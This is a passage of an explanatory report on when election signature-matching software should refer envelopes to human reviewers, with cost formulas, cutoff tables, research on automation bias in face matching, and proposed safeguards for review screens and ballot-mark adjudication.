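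The best rule is for the program to defer when a person is at least as likely as the program to decide the case correctly. If the program's best answer has a 90 percent chance of being right and the reviewer gets 85 percent of such cases right, the program should answer. If its answer has only a 70 percent chance of being right, it should defer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a penalty for deferring, so the program's expected loss must exceed the expert's by a set amount before it defers.

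Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, also account for changes in a person's accuracy during the day. Their system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were correct and defers less when accuracy falls. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. An election office would struggle to use it because the system needs feedback on whether the reviewer was right. The office may get that feedback days later if a voter cures a challenge, and it usually never gets any on signatures the reviewer accepted.

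### When a referral is worth making

Signature software usually has only two choices, because it may accept or refer but not reject. Whether a referral pays depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that someone other than the voter signed
- a, the cost of a false acceptance
- b, the cost of a false rejection
- r, the cost of a review
- f, the share of referred genuine signatures that the office ends up rejecting
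- m, the share of referred false signatures that it ends up accepting

Accepting the signature has an average cost of pa. Referring it costs r for the review, (1 − p)fb for genuine signatures that reviewers reject, and pma for false ones that they miss. Referral is therefore better when

pa > r + (1 − p)fb + pma,

which rearranges to

p > (r + fb) / (a(1 − m) + fb).

If reviewers never made mistakes and a false acceptance counted as a loss of 1, the cutoff would be r, as in Chow's rule. The table shows the effect of reviewers' errors when both kinds of mistake count equally and review adds no loss of its own.

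| Genuine signatures rejected after referral (f) | Cutoff if reviewers miss 20% of false ones | Cutoff if they miss 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Referring signatures to error-prone reviewers can cause valid ballots to be rejected. Suppose the software refers 10,000 signatures, and 100 of them are false. Reviewers who miss 20 percent of the false signatures will catch 80. If they also reject 0.5 percent of the genuine ones, about 50 voters lose their ballots, and the referrals do slightly more good than harm. If they reject 20 percent of the genuine ones, 1,980 voters lose their ballots, and the reviewers still catch only 80 false signatures.

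People will disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. Someone who considers a false acceptance ten times as bad as a false rejection would lower the 0.6 percent cutoff to 0.06 percent and the 20 percent cutoff to 2.4 percent. But some false acceptances do little harm, which is a reason for a higher cutoff. Florida officials told Wilding that spouses commonly sign each other's envelopes by accident, and in those cases both ballots still come from eligible voters.

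Reviewing signatures takes staff time, delays results, and gives voters the trouble of answering a letter. In an experiment described by UC Riverside (2026), people trusted an election less after learning that its results were late, even without any misinformation. Explaining the reasons for delays in advance substantially reduced this loss of trust, so an office can reduce the harm from delays without referring fewer signatures for review.

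### How curing changes the cutoff

A voter who cures a challenge does not lose the ballot, so f is the share of genuine signatures that reviewers challenge multiplied by the share of those challenges that voters do not cure. If reviewers challenge 20 percent of the genuine signatures they see and nobody can cure, the cutoff is 20 percent. If half the voters cure, f falls to 10 percent and the cutoff to 11.1 percent. If nine in ten cure, the cutoff is 2.4 percent. An office with a good cure process can therefore refer more signatures to reviewers.

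The gain is smaller if impostors can also pass the cure. If relatives "cure" a quarter of the false signatures that reviewers catch, the miss rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. With half of genuine voters curing, the cutoff is then 14.3 percent instead of 11.1 percent.

According to the University of Washington, county staff in Washington State compare the signature on a returned cure form with the one on file. A voter whose handwriting has changed could therefore fail again unless they cure the ballot with an identification number.

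Curing is a poor substitute for human review. If the office wrote to every voter whose signature the software flagged, and 40 percent did not answer, f would be 40 percent and the cutoff would be 33 percent. Reviewers help mainly by clearing genuine signatures before the office has to write to those voters.

### How strong the evidence from a score must be

Because false signatures are rare, a low score must be far more common among them than among genuine ones before p reaches the cutoff. The next table shows how many times more common it must be, again with a 20 percent miss rate.

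| Share of all envelopes with a false signature | To reach the 0.6% cutoff | To reach the 20% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 million | about 15,600 times | 625,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 62 times | 2,500 times |
| 0.225% (Street's assumption for Ohio) | about 3 times | about 111 times |

The first row uses a Brookings Institution estimate of mail ballot fraud reported in SciLine's *Voting by mail* (2026). The estimate counts only known cases and leaves out honest mix-ups, so the true share of false signatures is probably higher. Street's later article, *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024), also varies the prevalence of invalid signatures and the reviewers' accuracy to predict what officials will reject.

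An office should apply the cutoff to the signatures nearest its threshold, because those are the ones that moving the threshold would affect. In the earlier example with invented scores, 10 percent of genuine signatures and 80 percent of false ones scored below 40. Another 10 percent of each scored between 40 and 50, so a score in that range is no evidence of forgery. Under Street's assumption, the chance that a signature is false is about 1.8 percent below 40 and 0.225 percent between 40 and 50. With careful reviewers, only the first group is worth referring. If just one signature in 10,000 is false, even that group falls below the cutoff.

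Election offices cannot do this calculation yet, because a match score is not a probability. Someone would first have to use the county's own signature images to measure how often genuine and false signatures receive each score. The calculation also holds the number of false signatures fixed, but an office that sent almost no signatures to people for review might attract more false ones.

### How the software's answer affects reviewers

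Reviewers can make more or fewer errors when they know what the software concluded. "Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer advice in pathology, describes measuring this bias by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the computer's wrong answer.

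The experiments closest to signature review are on face matching, where people also decide whether two images come from the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw an earlier decision that the faces did or did not match. That decision swayed their ratings by a similar amount whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision is therefore not an independent check, even in an office without software.

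Telling people to ignore the software's label may not help. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after the researchers told them not to. Poor images probably make this worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face, and a pixelated signature might have a similar effect.

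In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had each of 94 participants judge some pairs of faces with advice from a real face-matching program, which was about 93 percent accurate, and some without. Participants did better with advice overall, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than they had with none. Part of that drop may have occurred because a real program tends to fail on pairs that people also find hard. Telling participants that the program was 95 percent or 70 percent accurate made no significant difference to their results, so showing reviewers an accuracy figure may achieve little.

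Showing reviewers a similarity score may mislead them less than showing them only a verdict. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches. They judged each pair unaided, then again with the computer's result. One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the verdict-only group became more inclined to say "match" and missed more mismatches. This shift affected even their unaided judgments, made before they saw the result for that pair. Asking reviewers to judge first therefore does not fully protect them from this shift if they see the software's verdict after every case.

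Kokje and colleagues later tested showing a score beside the verdict. The score raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and only when the verdict was right.

People may also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of mismatched face pairs when these made up 10 percent of all pairs, but a quarter when they made up 50 percent. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, but their rarest conditions had only four and two mismatches. False signatures make up far less than 10 percent even of referrals, so a miss rate of 50 percent is at least as plausible as 20 percent.

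These results may exaggerate the danger for experienced staff. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, as did three of the nine, where the bias was much weaker. Election reviewers also work on real tasks, but many are temporary staff with little training.

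In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of a computer's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If accepting a referred signature takes three clicks and rejecting it takes one, the screen design favours rejection. An office that presumes signatures are genuine should make acceptance easier.

### Trust, thresholds and blame

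*Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, a set of survey experiments published in 2025, examined public opinion of signature software. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally. They had no clear idea how confident a system should be before officials reject a ballot. They blamed election officials more than algorithms for mistakes, although this depended on the type of mistake and the respondent's party.

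If people trust both methods about equally, an election office can choose between them by cost and accuracy, but it cannot set the threshold by asking voters. Officials also should not expect to avoid blame for a lost vote by using a vendor's software. These answers are not evidence that the software deserves trust, because respondents had no special access to its error rates.

### Choices in designing the handover

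Few of the safeguards that an office might add have had a proper trial in an election.

| Design choice | Use in elections | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide voters' names | No known trial | Survey and student experiments with signatures |
| Hide scores until the first judgment | No known trial | Face-matching experiments |
| Refer cases when reviewers disagree | Maricopa County does this | No measurement of errors |
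| Check random automatic acceptances | Nevada requires it | Audits that compare reviewers' opinions |
| Plant test cases | No known trial | Airport baggage screening |
| Monitor referrals by group | No county in a 2020 Reuters survey had compared groups | Machine-learning studies |
| Limit reviewers' workload | Effect on accuracy untested | Radiology and computer simulations |
| State a reason for each referral | Effect on accuracy untested | Mixed results on computer explanations |

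Hiding names takes little extra work if the software already crops the signature from the envelope. Herndon and colleagues note that in Washington, printed names appear both on the ballot declaration and in the computer system reviewers use. They also cite a California study in which election observers seemed to challenge ballots partly by surname and party, so an office should hide names from observers' screens too. The benefit is uncertain because the names made little difference on average in Herndon's student experiment.

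Hiding the score from reviewers does not fully hide the software's result, because a reviewer who sees only referred signatures knows that none scored high enough for automatic acceptance. An office could mix in some signatures that the software accepted. If it added 2,000 of these to 10,000 referrals, one in six signatures under review would be an automatic acceptance, and the extra work would take about 13 hours at 150 signatures an hour.

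The same mixture would provide a random check of automatic acceptances. But if reviewers could reject the sampled ballots in the ordinary way, those voters would face a risk of rejection that other voters with high-scoring signatures avoid. The chance that such a signature is false is normally far below any cutoff in the table. The office should use the sample to measure the software's accuracy, and stop a ballot only on much stronger evidence than one reviewer's doubt.

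Disagreement between two reviewers is weak evidence of forgery. If each independently doubts 20 percent of genuine signatures and 80 percent of false ones, they will disagree about 32 percent of both kinds, so a split decision doesn't help tell them apart. If each doubts only 3 percent of genuine signatures and 90 percent of false ones, splits are about three times as common for false signatures. A split would then raise the chance that a signature is false from, say, 1 percent to 3 percent. Colorado's rule of treating a split as a match makes sense unless the case could be referred to further reviewers who are very accurate.

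The cutoff depends heavily on whether reviewers judge signatures independently. If two independent reviewers with the 20 and 80 percent rates must both doubt a signature before the office rejects it, f falls to 4 percent, m rises to 36 percent, and the cutoff is 5.9 percent. If the second reviewer copies the first, the cutoff stays at 20 percent.

Planted test cases would directly measure the false rejection rate (f) and the miss rate (m). Airports test screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An election office could add images of genuine and imitated signatures by known volunteers to the review queue, with no real ballots attached. If reviewers accepted 40 of 200 imitations, the estimated miss rate would be 20 percent, give or take about 5.5 points. Measuring a false rejection rate near 0.5 percent to within 0.2 points would take about 4,800 genuine signatures.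 The office would also have to check whether seeing more forgeries makes reviewers doubt more real voters.

Monitoring by group matters because referral exposes some voters to a greater risk of having a genuine signature rejected. If the software refers 20 percent of young voters and 5 percent of older ones, and reviewers then reject 2 percent of the genuine signatures referred from each group, young voters lose ballots four times as often. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a program abstain can raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, so overall figures can hide those gaps.

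*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines such two-track systems under British discrimination law, using credit and reoffending as examples. It argues that showing people an uncertain prediction with a warning is legally safer than withholding it, because everyone then gets the same kind of decision. It is unknown whether the warning improves decisions. The argument applies imperfectly to signatures, because a reviewer can ask a voter whether they signed the envelope but cannot check whether a borrower will default.

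Differences in how often voters cure challenged signatures make unequal referral worse. Suppose reviewers challenge 5 percent of referred genuine signatures in every age group. At the cure rates for Washington's youngest and oldest voters, the referral cutoff would be about 3.2 percent for voters aged 18 to 25 and 1.6 percent for those aged 66 or older. Referring a young voter's signature should therefore require stronger evidence, but the software probably refers young voters more often because their signatures change. Setting thresholds by age would be legally and politically difficult, but newer reference signatures and better ways of reaching young voters would reduce the same harm.

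The most concrete figures on workload come from medicine. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly clearing healthy cases fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If reviewers' accuracy on genuine signatures fell by as much, the cutoff without curing would rise from about 18 to 26 percent. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as rising while a person warms up and falling as they tire. An office could look for this pattern by spreading planted cases through a shift. Meanwhile, it could rotate staff and set a minimum time for challenging a signature. Herndon and colleagues cite reports that workers in many states have as little as five seconds per signature, and they suggest experiments with longer review times.

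The software's reason for referring a case would help most if it told the reviewer what to do next. For example, a reviewer told that part of the signature is missing from the image would check the paper envelope, and one told that the only reference signature is nine years old would search for a newer one. Giving the reviewer an argument for why the signatures differ could do harm. Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's answer whether or not it was correct.

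### The same questions for ballot marks

A scanner may decide either that a mark is a vote or that it is not, so both of Chow's boundaries apply. His assumption of a perfect reviewer is also more realistic for marks than for signatures. A panel with the whole paper ballot can interpret many marks almost without error, so the main drawback of a referral is the labour. If a wrongly counted or missed vote is 100 times as bad as the labour of one review, people should look at every mark whose chance of being a vote lies between 1 and 99 percent. It therefore makes sense to refer a wide range of uncertain marks to people, though a narrow range may save more votes when the software is checking signatures.

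Georgia's thresholds are based on how much of the oval a mark fills, not on the chance that the mark is a vote. An office could estimate that chance by having people examine a random sample of marks at each fill level. If 300 of 1,000 marks that fill 5 to 10 percent of the oval turned out to be clear votes, the lower threshold would be far too high. If only one turned out to be a clear vote, the threshold would be about right.

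Coloured highlighting on the adjudication screen could bias a panel, just as a label on a pair of faces can bias someone comparing them. To reduce this risk, panel members could mark their own reading of the page before the colours appear. Hiding candidates' names would stop members from knowing whom a decision helps, but they sometimes need the names, for example when a voter has circled one. It would be more practical to have two party representatives first decide separately.

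Random checks work better for ballot marks than for signatures because people can check the marks on the ballot itself. In a risk-limiting audit, people inspect randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Test ballots with known marks are easy to make, as Georgia's trial showed. Monitoring by voter group is much harder because ballots are anonymous. An election office can compare precincts, but it cannot directly compare older and younger voters.

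### Using no software, or letting it decide more

The cutoff gives some support to the policy of the eleven states that, according to the Movement Advancement Project, neither compare signatures nor check other identifying information. If false signatures are rare enough and reviewers inaccurate enough, no score justifies referring an envelope to a reviewer, and an office does better to accept every signed envelope and rely on other safeguards. A small county that compares signatures may also have little use for software, because its staff can check a few hundred envelopes in hours and will notice if someone has written "deceased" on one.

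Replacing software with a manual check of every signature exposes every genuine voter to reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers and the cure process together reject 0.5 percent of the genuine signatures they handle. Among a million genuine envelopes, a fully manual process would reject 5,000. If software first accepted 80 percent, the manual process would handle the other 200,000 and reject 1,000. The actual reduction would be smaller, because most signatures that software accepts are also easy for people to verify.

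One argument for giving software more authority comes from face-matching research. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person working with an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, though some skilled participants did better. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study often overruled a system that made no mistakes.

That is a reasonable case for more automatic acceptances, especially where reviewers reject many genuine signatures, but a poor one for automatic rejection. Mueller and colleagues' system made no errors on 144 matching pairs, but a system that wrongly rejected 2 percent of matches would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that well. A 2 percent error rate would mean rejecting 20,000 of every million genuine signatures. Election software also has no comparable public record of accuracy.

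An early text asking the voter to confirm the signature is the one step software could safely start without a reviewer, provided that voters who don't reply are no worse off. A reply from a genuine voter would save the staff a review. A county could test this by texting a random half of the voters whose signatures the software flags, then comparing how many ballots it finally rejects in each half.
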